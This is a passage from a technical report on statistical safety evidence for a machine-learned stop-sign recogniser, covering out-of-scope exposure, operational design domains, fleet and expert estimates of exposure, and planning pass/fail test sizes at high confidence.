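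The developer can set a separate failure rate for a named out-of-scope condition that testers can sample. Kläs and colleagues assume later in their example that half of the out-of-scope demands arise because the vehicle is outside Germany. If all of these are in France, French stop signs account for 0.00025 of all demands, and testers can photograph them. The developer can then give French signs their own failure rate and keep the rate at 1 for the remaining 0.00025 of demands, such as those involving redesigned signs.

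This test can be small. If the recogniser detects 88 randomly chosen French stop signs without a miss, its failure rate in France is at most 0.1 at a confidence level of 0.9999. The required rate in Germany then rises from 0.0015 to about 0.00173. Even a failure rate of zero in France would raise it only to 0.00175, so the bound of 0.1 already gives nine tenths of the possible increase. The French failure rate is multiplied by a very small exposure, so reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 would make little difference.

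Other kinds of evidence are poor substitutes for even a small test, however. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined a network that detects cars in laser scans and rejects detections it is unsure about. They chose the rejection threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, and checked whether the share of false detections stayed within its limit in another. A false detection is the opposite error to a missed stop sign, but carrying a result from one condition to another poses the same problem. When they moved a threshold from clear weather to rain, the average share of false detections rose from 0.09 to 0.17, against a limit of 0.1. Yet the standard score for how well the network's uncertainty separates correct from false detections rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. A developer who looked only at that score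 would have missed the increase in false detections. Patel and Jung conclude that a target met in one condition must be tested in another before it counts as evidence there.

Their study also shows that such a test can easily be too small. Successive laser scans, like successive camera images, are not independent. Patel and Jung got a clear answer in 168 of their 240 comparisons when they counted every scan as a separate trial, but in only 5 when they counted whole recordings, because each part of the rain data contained no more than 12 recordings. The 88 French stop signs should therefore come from 88 separate places on roads that German drivers use in France. If the safety argument relies on both the German and the French test, their chances of error add up. Dividing the permitted chance of error between the tests, as Patel and Jung do, raises the number of French signs needed from 88 to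 94.

The large German test might be able to replace part of the French one. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) object to the common practice of either reusing old evidence in full or discarding it. In their example, an automated car has driven without failure in winter and continues in the same city in summer. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with that belief, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones.

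The method suits a move to easier conditions. To apply it to France, the assessor would have to believe that a recogniser trained in Germany performs at least as well in France as in Germany, but the Austrian results suggest the opposite. The method also yields only modest confidence. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 winter scenarios raises confidence from 0.844 to 0.899, and further winter driving adds little, while the stop-sign example requires 0.9999.

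How much worse a model performs abroad also depends on the model. Zhao and colleagues tested sign recognisers on ten image collections. For each collection from a particular region, they removed that region's images from the training data. CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with text, did well, while results for other kinds of network varied. A failure rate measured in France therefore applies only to the version of the recogniser that was tested, and the developer has to measure it again after retraining.

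Once the makers have named France as a condition, collected its signs and committed themselves to repeating the test, they may consider moving it into the scope. If the amount of driving in France stays the same, the move doesn't change the calculated total, because the French failure rate is still multiplied by the same share of demands. The makers are already doing the work of supporting France, and a scope that includes it would describe what they have tested. However, a recogniser with a proven failure rate of at most 0.1 might miss one French sign in ten, which is 50 times the overall target. That is good enough for an occasional trip that the makers advise against, but it doesn't justify telling customers that the system works in France.

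### Choosing the width of the scope

Under the worst-case premise, widening the scope can never make the calculated total worse as long as traffic and the model stay the same, because it replaces an assumed failure rate of 1 with a measured one. It can, however, bring harder cases into the test. Suppose the makers move France into the scope, that it still accounts for 0.00025 of demands, and that the recogniser misses 0.0014 of German signs and one French sign in ten. The measured in-scope rate rises slightly, to about 0.00142, but the required test rate rises from 0.0015 to 0.00175, so the recogniser passes by a wider margin.

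However, traffic will probably change. If the makers advertise the system for use in France, more people will drive it there. Suppose French stop signs then make up 1% of all demands. At one miss in ten, they alone contribute 0.001 to the failure probability. This brings the recogniser's total to about 0.0026, well above the target. Retraining it on French signs may solve this, but it may also change the miss rate in Germany, so the makers would have to repeat the German test.

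Patel and Jung describe a safeguard against changes in traffic, which is to require a component to meet its limit in every condition separately. It then meets the limit in any mixture of those conditions, because an average over them can never exceed the rate in the worst one. Under this rule, a developer would include France in the scope only after the recogniser had met the same limit there as in Germany, and any country in the scope ought to meet that standard. This takes a French test as large as the German one instead of 88 images. Patel and Jung also report that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to pass on the information when a component meets its safety requirements for only part of its inputs.

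Narrowing the scope removes hard cases from the test, but it doesn't stop drivers from encountering them. If the recogniser does badly at night, the makers could specify it for daylight only. But if a tenth of all encounters with stop signs happen at night and drivers keep using the system then, q rises by 0.1, which is 50 times the target.

A narrower scope helps only if something keeps the component from being used outside it. Suppose the recogniser misses one sign in 50 in heavy snow. Excluding heavy snow lowers the total failure rate only if fewer than one in 50 of the snowy demands still reach the component, because each of those now counts as a miss. Pai therefore requires the surrounding system to ensure that the learned component receives only inputs from its specified domain.

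This is also a reason to draw the boundary where a machine can check it. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that monitors also have to use the description of an operational design domain to detect whether the system is still within it. A GPS receiver can detect whether a car is in Germany, but "good visibility" is not a usable boundary until someone defines it in terms of something the car can measure.

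The makers can also widen the scope in steps. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) suggests starting with a vehicle that drives very cautiously in a broad range of conditions. Engineers then validate small operating domains one after another, and the vehicle drives less cautiously in each one they have validated. A car with a stop-sign recogniser might slow down at every intersection in France until the French test is complete. The scope for normal driving would stay narrow, but leaving it would delay the passengers rather than endanger anyone.

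### What an average leaves out

Out-of-scope demands cluster in particular journeys, but the formula treats them as if they were spread evenly over all journeys. Suppose 200 drivers each pass 600 stop signs a year, and one of them passes 30 of hers on a two-week trip to France. French signs then make up 0.00025 of the group's demands. If the recogniser misses all of them, this driver experiences 30 unflagged misses on the trip, while the others experience about one a year each at the required rate of 0.0015. Few people would accept her miss rate in France, even though the group's average is acceptable. The misses cluster because an unfamiliar sign design lasts for the whole trip, whereas a gust of rain or a low sun typically disturbs a sensor for only a few seconds.

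Changes over time cause the same difficulty. If the authorities replace old stop signs over a year, the exposure might rise from zero to 0.001 and average 0.0005. A recogniser with an in-scope rate of 0.0015 meets the target on average, but by the end of the year its failure probability is about 0.0025. Pai notes that a failure probability is constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable, so the developer has to consider the period for which that holds. If the exposure grows steadily, the developer should use the value at the end of the period in the formula.

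Setting the out-of-scope failure rate to 1 gives the worst case for the component but not for the vehicle, because failures outside the scope can also do more damage. The target of 0.002 relied on the rest of the vehicle to catch 399 out of 400 unflagged misses, for example with a digital map. If that map covers only Germany, it contains no French stop signs, and the vehicle drives through every one that the camera misses. With French signs at 0.00025 of demands and a failure rate of 1, the vehicle would drive through 0.00025 of all stop signs, which is 50 times the limit of 0.000005 derived earlier. Even with the tested bound of one miss in ten, it could be five times the limit.

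A developer can allow for this by giving out-of-scope failures a greater weight. If each is k times as likely to cause harm as a failure on a German street, the required test rate is

r = (p* − k × s × q) / (1 − q).

With s = 1 and q = 0.0005, a weight of four is enough to use up the target. For the car with the German map, the weight in France would be 400.

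## Estimating how often the component will be used outside its scope

So far, this report has taken the out-of-scope exposure q to be 0.0005. Kläs and colleagues name the kinds of data behind this figure but don't show the calculation. They add that developers can rarely derive q from statistics alone and usually need expert judgement too.

### Writing the scope as conditions someone can check

Before anyone can count out-of-scope demands, the makers have to define the scope with conditions that have a yes-or-no answer for every demand. "Public streets in Germany" doesn't determine whether the scope includes a stop sign at the exit of a supermarket car park, or one whose design is newer than the test.

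*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a domain as a set of attributes, each with a data type; for example, country would be an entry from a list and brightness would be a number. A demand is then in scope if all its values lie within the permitted ranges. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), prescribes a hierarchy of such attributes and a format for writing them down. A summary by the reseller iTeh Standards, also titled *Road Vehicles*, divides them into static attributes, such as signage and road geometry, and dynamic ones, such as weather and lighting.

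A scope defined by geography can easily omit the state of the vehicle. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) groups the conditions into the road environment, the behaviour of the automated system and the state of the vehicle, such as a minimum tyre pressure. For the stop-sign recogniser, the vehicle's state includes the state of the camera. A misaligned camera produces images unlike any in the test, even on a German street.

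The recogniser's scope might therefore require that the vehicle is on a road in Germany that the map marks as public, that the sign has a design that was in force when the testers collected their images, and that the camera is clean and correctly aligned. Weather isn't a condition because the example's scope includes all German weather. If the maker excluded rain above a certain intensity, that would add a condition, and driving in heavier rain would also take the recogniser outside its scope.

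### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

Experts can't always write down such ranges, especially where the permissible value of one attribute depends on another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) therefore derives the boundary from records of normal operation. Each recorded state, such as a combination of speed and altitude, becomes the centre of a bell-shaped function that is 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. If αᵢ(x) is the value of the i-th function at a new state x, the overall affinity is

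α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

A state is in scope if its affinity reaches a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using records held back from the construction, so that the probability of a new normal state falling below it is at most a chosen value. If the developer also has examples of states that must stay out of scope, the method narrows the nearest functions until the affinity at each example is low enough.

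The paper applies this to a collision avoidance system for aircraft. For the system's vertical part, it used 622,110 recorded states and compared the derived region with the known scope. More than 99% of the test states inside the derived region were in scope. But with the threshold set to exclude at most 10% of normal records, the region contained only 59% of the in-scope test states, because the recorded aircraft had never visited large parts of the permitted range.

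That 10% would be too high for the stop-sign calculation, because if one normal demand in ten falls outside the scope by construction, q can be as high as 0.1, which is 50 times the whole target. The developer would have to choose an exclusion probability well below 0.0005, and even 0.0005 requires at least 1,999 held-back records. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of held-back records, so it doesn't provide a confidence of 0.9999.

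The derived boundary also gives no value for q, because the method merges near-identical records before drawing it, so a state that occurs every day counts the same as one that occurred once. The paper warns that the region shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. The boundary is most useful for finding combinations of conditions that the experts overlooked, and a developer still has to estimate how often the vehicles will leave the region.

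### Listing the ways of leaving the scope

Once the conditions are fixed, the developer can list the ways each could be violated. Hodge and colleagues name some non-geographic causes, such as a blurred camera, a loose sensor mounting, and heavier rain or fog than the designers anticipated. New objects and changed rules also belong on the list if they take the recogniser outside its scope, as a redesigned sign does.

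Data can help complete the list. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, tested a way to do this on a lidar system with about 20,000 recorded instances, most from European motorways. Two experts first named conditions they expected to cause missed objects, such as objects hiding one another, and drew a network showing how these conditions act. The researchers estimated the network's probabilities from one part of the data and searched the rest for scenes with more improbable results than chance would explain. The experts inspected those scenes for causes they had not listed, such as cars loaded on a trailer. This search was for conditions in which perception works badly, and these may well lie inside the scope, but the same method can also reveal ways of leaving the scope that are missing from the list.

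For each entry, the developer then looks for a source of frequencies. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) mentions traffic and crash data, recordings of everyday driving, weather records and reports on road maintenance. It cautions that developers would have to look at such data in an entirely new way to learn how often conditions occur, and that dependencies between the conditions are a further challenge. A made-up breakdown for the stop-sign example could look like this, keeping the assumption of Kläs and colleagues that half the exposure comes from driving outside Germany:

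| Way of leaving the scope | Main source | Share of demands |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle outside Germany | GPS records of the fleet, map of stop signs | 0.00025 |
| Private ground, such as factory yards | GPS records, map | 0.00012 |
| Sign design newer than the test | Authorities' plans, past rate of change | 0.00006 |
| Camera dirty or misaligned | Diagnostic and workshop records | 0.00004 |
| Anything not listed | Review of random images | 0.00003 |
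| **Total, q** | | **0.00050** |

A demand can meet two of these conditions at once, such as when a driver with a dirty camera is in France. Adding the shares counts that demand twice, so if the individual shares are right, the total may be too high but not too low. Multiplying probabilities to correct for the overlap would require assuming that the conditions are independent, and the small gain is rarely worth that assumption.

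These shares include every out-of-scope demand, whether or not the vehicle could recognise it as such. Credit for automatic recognition comes later in the calculation.

### From driving time to demands

Most of these sources measure something other than demands. GPS records give hours or kilometres, and weather stations give hours of rain. If t is the share of driving time outside the scope, and stop signs are w times as frequent there as inside, then

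q = w × t / (w × t + 1 − t).

Suppose 0.05% of driving time is out of scope. For someone who drives 300 hours a year, that is nine minutes. If stop signs are equally frequent everywhere, q is 0.0005 and the required test rate r is 0.0015. But suppose the same nine minutes are spent on factory premises with eight stop signs an hour, compared with two an hour on public streets. The driver then passes 1.2 stop signs a year on the premises and 599.7 elsewhere, so q is 1.2/600.9, or about 0.001997. This is almost the whole target, so r falls to about 0.000003, which allows the recogniser to miss only one German stop sign in about 330,000.

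An estimate based on driving time can also overstate out-of-scope use. A lorry that crosses France on motorways may spend a whole day there without meeting a stop sign, and the estimate would then reserve part of the target for demands that never occur. The developer can avoid both errors by matching the GPS tracks with a map of stop signs and counting the signs passed, which is why the table lists a map as well as the GPS records.

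A maker who limits the scope by weather needs to convert weather data in the same way. If it snows heavily in 1% of all hours, the share of demands in heavy snow is probably below 1%, because some people leave the car at home. It could be higher if the snow falls mostly at rush hour.

### What fleet records can support

If the developer has a representative sample of demands, the most direct method is to classify each one as inside or outside the scope and compute an upper confidence bound on q. If q were 0.0005, the probability of finding no out-of-scope demands in n independent demands would be 0.9995ⁿ, which falls to 0.0001 when n is about 18,400. If a sample of that size contains no out-of-scope demands, the developer can therefore conclude that q is at most 0.0005 at a confidence level of 0.9999.

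One out-of-scope demand in the sample raises the necessary sample size to about 23,500. A sample of 100,000 may contain at most 25 such demands, even though a q of exactly 0.0005 would produce 50 on average. At that size, the observed share must therefore be no more than half the value the developer wants to claim.

How the fleet collects its records matters as much as how many it collects. If vehicles save an image only when the recogniser reports a stop sign, the records leave out every sign it missed. If q is 0.001 and the recogniser misses half of all out-of-scope signs, the records will show a share of only about 0.0005. If it missed all of them, as the worst-case premise assumes, the records would contain no out-of-scope demands and q would appear to be zero. The vehicles therefore have to save images at random, or wherever a map shows a stop sign, and people have to check them. Relying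 on a map alone is not enough, because it may lack the newest signs.

The figures above also assume that demands are independent, but demands from the same vehicle are not. Suppose each driver passes 600 stop signs a year, and one driver in 50 passes 30 of them on holiday in France while the others stay in Germany. The true q is then 0.001. A developer who records 31 drivers for a year has 18,600 demands. If none of them involves a French sign, the developer would claim a bound of 0.0005 with a confidence of 0.9999. The probability that none of the 31 drivers went to France is 0.98³¹, or about 53%, so the developer would claim a bound of half the true value more often than not.

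The independent unit here is the driver, or the vehicle if each vehicle has only one driver. If none of 917 randomly chosen drivers leaves Germany in a year, at most 1% of drivers do so, again at a confidence of 0.9999. If the developer can also show that drivers who leave pass at most 5% of their stop signs for the year abroad, and that all drivers pass about the same number of signs, q is at most 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Without the 5% limit, the developer would have to assume that anyone who leaves Germany stays away all year, and would need about 18,400 drivers to get the same bound on q.

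The unit to count is different for other ways of leaving the scope. A lens may stay dirty for one trip, so the developer could count each trip separately. If the scope excludes heavy snow, one storm can put thousands of vehicles outside it on the same afternoon, so the developer has to count storms or winter days rather than vehicles. The records should also cover at least a full year, because a sample from February would miss the summer holidays.

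### Where there are no records

No fleet has records of a sign design that the authorities have not yet introduced. For such entries, the developer has to ask experts for estimates. Kläs and colleagues refer readers to *Uncertain Judgements*, a 2006 handbook on expert elicitation by O'Hagan and colleagues.

A structured elicitation starts with a question that has a definite answer, such as "Of the next 100,000 stop signs our vehicles meet, how many will have a design that was not in the test?" Several experts with different knowledge, perhaps from a road authority and a fleet operator, answer it separately. Each gives a range, then a best guess, and explains their reasons. The experts then read one another's reasons and may revise their answers before a facilitator combines them. In some procedures, the facilitator also asks questions they already know the answers to, and gives more weight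 to experts whose ranges contain the true answer about as often as those experts claimed.

These precautions address well-known biases. People tend to state ranges that are too narrow, judge events they can easily recall as more frequent than they are, and stay close to the first number they hear. The last bias is a particular danger here because everyone in the project may know that the estimate of q must be 0.0005 for the existing test to suffice. The facilitator should keep that figure from the experts and include some experts who have no interest in the release date.

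None of this produces a confidence of 0.9999. Kläs and colleagues want expert estimates to be pessimistic enough for the stated confidence level, but nobody could check whether they are, because testing whether an expert's bounds fail only once in 10,000 times would take tens of thousands of questions with known answers.

A small doubt about q, the probability that a demand is out of scope, can affect the result more than the estimate itself. Suppose a panel is 99% sure that q is at most 0.0004 but can't rule out any value in the other 1% of cases. The average probability could then be as high as 0.99 × 0.0004 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.0104, which is five times the target. If crude fleet data show that q can't exceed 0.05, the average falls to at most about 0.0009. A firm ceiling from poor data may therefore help more than further discussion of the best guess. An average is still weaker than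 a bound held with 0.9999 confidence, and the safety argument should make clear which parts of q rest on judgement.

### Conditions that nobody listed

The last row of the table is for ways of leaving the scope that the developer has not thought of. A developer who calculates q by adding up separate estimates for each listed condition needs this row, because the sum would otherwise omit everything that isn't on the list. The row is unnecessary if q is estimated directly from a random sample of demands, since rare conditions appear in the sample in proportion to their frequency and reviewers can classify a strange image as out of scope without having expected it.

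Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate this remainder while they were breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen is

f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the size of the sample.

Suppose reviewers look at 100,000 random demands and sort the out-of-scope ones by kind. Most belong to kinds that turn up repeatedly, but three are the only ones of their kind: a stop sign on a film set, one seen through a cracked windscreen, and an obsolete design that a village never replaced. The estimated probability that a further demand will be of a new out-of-scope kind is 3/100,000, or 0.00003, as in the table. This works because, if any one demand is removed from the sample, its kind is missing from the remaining 99,999 exactly when it was the only one of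 its kind. That is true of three demands in 100,000, so a further demand should show a new kind about that often. The three kinds now go on the list and get shares of their own.

Only out-of-scope kinds count towards f₁ here. A stop sign with a bird's nest on it may be the only one of its kind in the sample, but on a public German street it doesn't count, because it is in scope and the failure test already covers such cases. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar restriction. It estimates the probability that an AI system will fail in a way that testers have not yet seen, so it counts an observation only if it is both a failure and new.

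Three images are very few to base an estimate on, and the formula would have given zero if there had been none. The usual upper bounds add a margin that depends only on the sample size and the confidence level. For 100,000 demands at 0.9999 confidence, a common version of this margin is more than 0.02, over ten times the target. It is simpler to freeze the list and draw a fresh sample, because each new demand then either is of an unlisted kind or isn't, and the ordinary calculation applies. But showing that the remainder is at most 0.00003 would take about 307,000 independent demands, none of an unlisted kind. The last row of the table is therefore only an estimate, and the direct count remains the better evidence for q as a whole.

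Li and colleagues give a bound that stays valid when testers check it repeatedly and stop as soon as it is low enough, which would invalidate an ordinary bound. Their method works like a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and repeatedly bets that the probability of seeing something new is below a value u. Each observation multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(u − Z), where λ is the stake, between 0 and 1, and Z is 1 if the observation is of something new and 0 if it isn't. At a confidence of 0.9999, the tester can claim a probability below u once the capital reaches 10,000. With the highest stake and a u of 0.0005, this takes about 18,400 observations with nothing new, hardly more than a fixed-size sample would need. However, a single observation of something new would multiply the capital by 0.0005. The actual method therefore averages over many stakes and starting points, which makes it slower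 when nothing new appears but much less vulnerable to early discoveries.

In their experiment with recorded sessions of AI coding assistants, bringing the bound below 0.1 took about 3,000 sessions on average. The allowance for the stop-sign recogniser is 200 times smaller than 0.1. There may also be many rare conditions, each with a tiny probability. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with such a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios before release may be unaffordable. There is no general mathematical way around this, because no estimator of the unseen probability is consistent for every possible distribution, as *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes.

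The result also depends on what the reviewers call a "kind". In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) divided 1,533 recordings from body-worn motion sensors into 14 kinds by activity alone, 44 when they added the tilt of the sensor, and 78 when they also added the intensity of movement. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples. These results use observed shares, which are zero for anything never seen, so they don't measure the probability of unseen kinds. Still, if reviewers record the exact lighting and angle of every stop sign, each image becomes unique and f₁/n approaches 1. They should fix the kinds in advance, and separate two situations only if they would need separate frequency estimates.

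All these methods assume that the next demand comes from the same distribution as the sample. The method of Li and colleagues can correct for a known difference between the two. If testers sample border regions five times as often as drivers visit them, each discovery there is given one-fifth of the weight. No such correction exists for a sign design that the authorities introduce after the review. Its probability was zero while the reviewers were collecting images, so even a perfect estimate of the unseen probability at that time would not have included it.

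### A claim with an expiry date

Kläs and colleagues allow for such changes by making q an increasing function of time, q(t). They don't give its form, but a straight line shows the consequences. Suppose q is zero when the testers collect their images and reaches 0.0005 after 12 months:

q(t) = 0.0005 × t / 12, with t in months.

A test that supports a miss rate of at most 0.0015 then supports the overall target of 0.002 for 12 months. After that, the total may exceed the target even though neither the recogniser nor its test result has changed. If the test supported a rate of 0.001, the claim would hold for 24 months, and at 0.0005 it would hold for 36. After 48 months, q reaches 0.002, which is the whole target, so no test of the original scope could support the claim.

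The 12 months start when the makers collect the test images, not when they sell the vehicle. If they release the system six months after collecting the images, six months remain at release. A car sold five months after release has one month left.

A line that starts at zero suits new sign designs but not holidays abroad, which cause out-of-scope demands from the first day. Suppose instead that 0.00025 of demands are out of scope from the start and that the share grows by another 0.00025 a year. Then q is again 0.0005 after 12 months but takes 84 months rather than 48 to reach 0.002. A single value of q for the first year can't distinguish these cases, so the developer should estimate the constant and growing parts separately.

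Some changes don't follow a straight line. Suppose the authorities introduce a new stop sign and replace one old sign in 20 each year, spread evenly over traffic. The new design then accounts for 0.0005 of demands in less than four days. If the recogniser's miss rate on the old design is 0.0015 and the developer has to assume that it misses every new sign, the claim expires within the first week. A small test showing a miss rate of at most 0.1 on the new design would extend this to about five weeks. An estimate of 0.0005 for the first year therefore assumes that no national redesign is coming, and the developer should ask the authorities whether one is planned.

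### Revising the estimate from field records

After release, data from real traffic can replace the forecast. Hodge and colleagues call for the makers to maintain a safety case throughout the system's life, and for the system to log any violation that would invalidate it. The first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, also requires continuous monitoring and reporting in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as a set of common safety requirements with a shared method of validation.

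To estimate q, the makers can regularly draw a random sample of demands from the fleet and count those outside the scope. With 100,000 independent demands and an allowance of 0.0005, they should act at the 26th out-of-scope demand, because the sample then no longer supports the claim. By the 51st, the best estimate of q would already exceed the allowance. Even if the linear forecast is right, a sample taken after six months will contain 25 such demands on average, so it will fail to confirm the claim almost half the time. The makers therefore need a larger sample or a test result with more margin.

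The chance of error also accumulates over repeated checks. Twelve monthly checks, each at a confidence of 0.9999, have a combined chance of error of up to 0.0012. To keep the total at 0.0001, each check can be allowed only a twelfth of that, which raises the number of demands that must be observed without an out-of-scope case from about 18,400 to about 23,400. The method of Li and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because it relies on the unseen probability never rising.

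A higher q doesn't always require a new test. If the bound rises from 0.0005 to 0.0008, the required test rate falls from 0.0015 to 0.0012, which the original test may already support. If it doesn't, the makers can test more images from the original scope, provided the recogniser is good enough to pass. More testing won't stop q from growing, however. If new sign designs are the cause, the lasting remedy is to add them to the scope, collect a new representative sample that includes them, and test again. Once the old result expires, the makers have to restrict the system's use or withdraw the claim until the new result is available.

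## Planning the test: sample size, permitted failures and confidence

With an out-of-scope exposure of 0.0005, the recogniser may miss at most 0.0015 of the stop signs on German streets. To show with a sample that it meets this limit, testers must decide in advance how many images to collect and how many misses to permit. The calculation below assumes that the images are drawn independently from German traffic and labelled correctly.

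### The exact upper bound

If the true miss rate is p, the probability of seeing k or fewer misses in n images is

P(k or fewer misses) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0 to k.

Clopper and Pearson turned this formula into an upper bound in 1934. Their method keeps the observed number of misses fixed and raises p until the probability of seeing that many misses or fewer becomes too low. In the earlier test of 1,000 images with 2 misses, a true rate of 0.004 was quite compatible with the result. At a true rate of 0.01, the probability of 2 or fewer misses is about 0.27%, and at 0.0138 it is about 0.01%. The upper bound at a confidence level of 0.9999 is therefore about 0.0138, about seven times the observed rate of 0.002.

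Whatever the true miss rate is, the bound falls below it only when a test produces so few misses that a recogniser with that rate would produce that few in less than one test in 10,000. Statisticians call the bound "exact" because it uses the binomial formula instead of a bell-curve approximation. It is slightly cautious because misses come in whole numbers, so the chance of the bound being too low is usually a little under one in 10,000.

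### From the bound to a pass rule

Before the test, the developer can work out the most misses the recogniser can make with the bound still within the required rate r. This limit is the largest k for which a recogniser with a true rate of exactly r would have a probability of at most 1 − CL of producing k or fewer misses.

For a test of 100,000 images and the full target of 0.002, Kläs and colleagues require fewer than 149 misses, so at most 148. The exact calculation permits 149, because a recogniser with a true rate of 0.002 has a probability of 0.0000955 of missing 149 or fewer, just under the permitted 0.0001. For 150 or fewer, the probability is 0.00013, which is too high. The published rule is therefore one miss stricter than necessary, which errs on the safe side and makes the test only slightly harder to pass.

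The recogniser has to meet the stricter rate of 0.0015. The same calculation then gives a limit of 106 misses, with a probability of 0.0000933. Reserving 0.0005 for out-of-scope use has cut the permitted misses from 149 to 106. The observed rate has to be at most 0.00106, about 30% below the rate the test is meant to support.

### Tests that permit no failures

The smallest possible test permits no misses at all. A recogniser with a true rate of r gets through n images without a miss with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − CL and solving for n gives

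n = ln(1 − CL) / ln(1 − r).

| Required rate r | Images at CL 0.95 | Images at CL 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 1,497 | 4,601 |
| 0.0015 | 1,996 | 6,136 |
| 0.0010 | 2,995 | 9,206 |
| 0.0005 | 5,990 | 18,417 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 92,099 |

Raising the confidence from 0.95 to 0.9999 makes the permitted chance of error 500 times smaller but only about triples the number of images, n, because n depends on the logarithm of that chance. Similarly, the 4,600 failure-free demands given in IEC 61508 support a failure rate of at most 0.001 at 0.99 confidence and at most 0.002 at 0.9999.

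A lower required failure rate calls for a much larger test. For small r, the formula is close to n = 9.21/r at a confidence of 0.9999, so halving the rate doubles the test, and n grows without limit as r approaches zero. If the out-of-scope exposure rises from 0.0005 to 0.0015, the required rate falls and the smallest test grows from about 6,100 images to 18,400. At an exposure of 0.0019 it takes about 92,000, and at 0.002 no number of images is enough. A developer in that position should reduce the exposure rather than collect more images.

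### The chance that a good recogniser passes

The confidence level protects the public from a recogniser that passes even though it misses too many signs. The developer faces the opposite risk, that a good enough recogniser fails because the sample happened to contain many difficult images. This risk is high in the no-failure test. A recogniser with a true miss rate of 0.001 meets the requirement of 0.0015, but it would classify all 6,136 images without a miss only about once in 460 attempts. A recogniser would have to miss no more than one sign in about 27,500 to have an 80% chance of passing, which is some 40 times better than required.

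Larger tests that permit some misses are fairer to a recogniser that meets the required failure rate. The table below shows the results of applying the rule for r = 0.0015, at a confidence of 0.9999, to a recogniser whose true failure rate is 0.001.

| Images | Permitted misses | Permitted observed rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,136 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 20,000 | 11 | 0.00055 | 2% |
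| 50,000 | 44 | 0.00088 | 22% |
| 100,000 | 106 | 0.00106 | 75% |
| 150,000 | 170 | 0.00113 | 95% |
| 200,000 | 237 | 0.00119 | over 99% |

All six tests protect the public equally. The extra images only help the developer, who has to weigh their cost against the cost of failing with a good product. With 100,000 images and 106 permitted misses, a recogniser with a true miss rate of 0.001 still fails one time in four. One with a true rate of 0.0012 passes about 11% of the time, and one at 0.0014, which also meets the requirement, passes about once in 600 attempts. So in practice, a recogniser's true miss rate has to be about a third below the required rate before a test of this size is worth running.

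Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, plan their tests this way from the start. In their example, a car brakes for stationary objects, and at most one in 1,000 of its perception system's measurements may overestimate the distance by so much that the car doesn't brake. They suppose that the true rate is half this limit and ask for an 80% chance of passing. At 95% confidence, this takes 19,439 samples. A test that permits no failures would take only 2,995, but a system with that true rate would pass it only 22% of the time. However, the plan needs a guess at the true rate, which the developer can get only from earlier tests on other data.

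### Retraining and testing again

Suppose the recogniser has a true miss rate of 0.002. It misses 200 signs in a test of 100,000 images and fails. The developers add those 200 images to the training data, and the new version recognises 100 of them, perhaps because it has memorised those streets. It is no better on any other street. When the developers repeat the test on the same images, it misses 100 signs, which is within the permitted 106. It therefore passes at a stated confidence of 0.9999, although it still misses one German stop sign in 500.

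If the model had memorised all the test images, it would have missed none of them, and the formula would have given an upper bound of 0.000092. The bound is valid only if the developers chose the model without using the test sample. Once they have used the images to improve it, adjusting the confidence level cannot correct the bound, because nobody knows how much of the improvement carries over to other streets. Kläs and colleagues therefore require test data that the developers have not used to train or optimise the model. Choosing the best of five finished models by their test results also counts as optimisation.

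Repeated testing causes a milder problem even when the developers never see the images, because the chance of error grows with each test, as it does with each check of the exposure. If they test ten unfit versions, the chance that at least one passes by luck is up to one in 1,000.

An independent tester can remedy this milder problem fairly easily by keeping the images sealed, reporting only "pass" or "fail", and setting the number of attempts beforehand. For ten attempts, each must meet a confidence of 0.99999, which lowers the permitted misses from 106 to 100. The same images can then be used for all ten, because a "fail" doesn't show the developers which signs the recogniser missed. However, the stricter limit lowers the chance that a recogniser with a true miss rate of 0.001 passes a given attempt from 75% to just over 50%.

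This stops working as soon as the tester reveals more, such as the number of misses or some of the missed images. Developers will usually want these details because they show what needs fixing. They can have them, but the test set then becomes development data, and the next version needs a fresh sample. Anyone who expects to fail once or twice should therefore collect several test sets at the outset. Every later update to the model will also need a new one.

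### Testing a neural network region by region

Counting misses treats the model as a black box. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) propose a test that also takes the network's internals into account. Their example is a freight train with no staff on board that must detect obstacles on the track.

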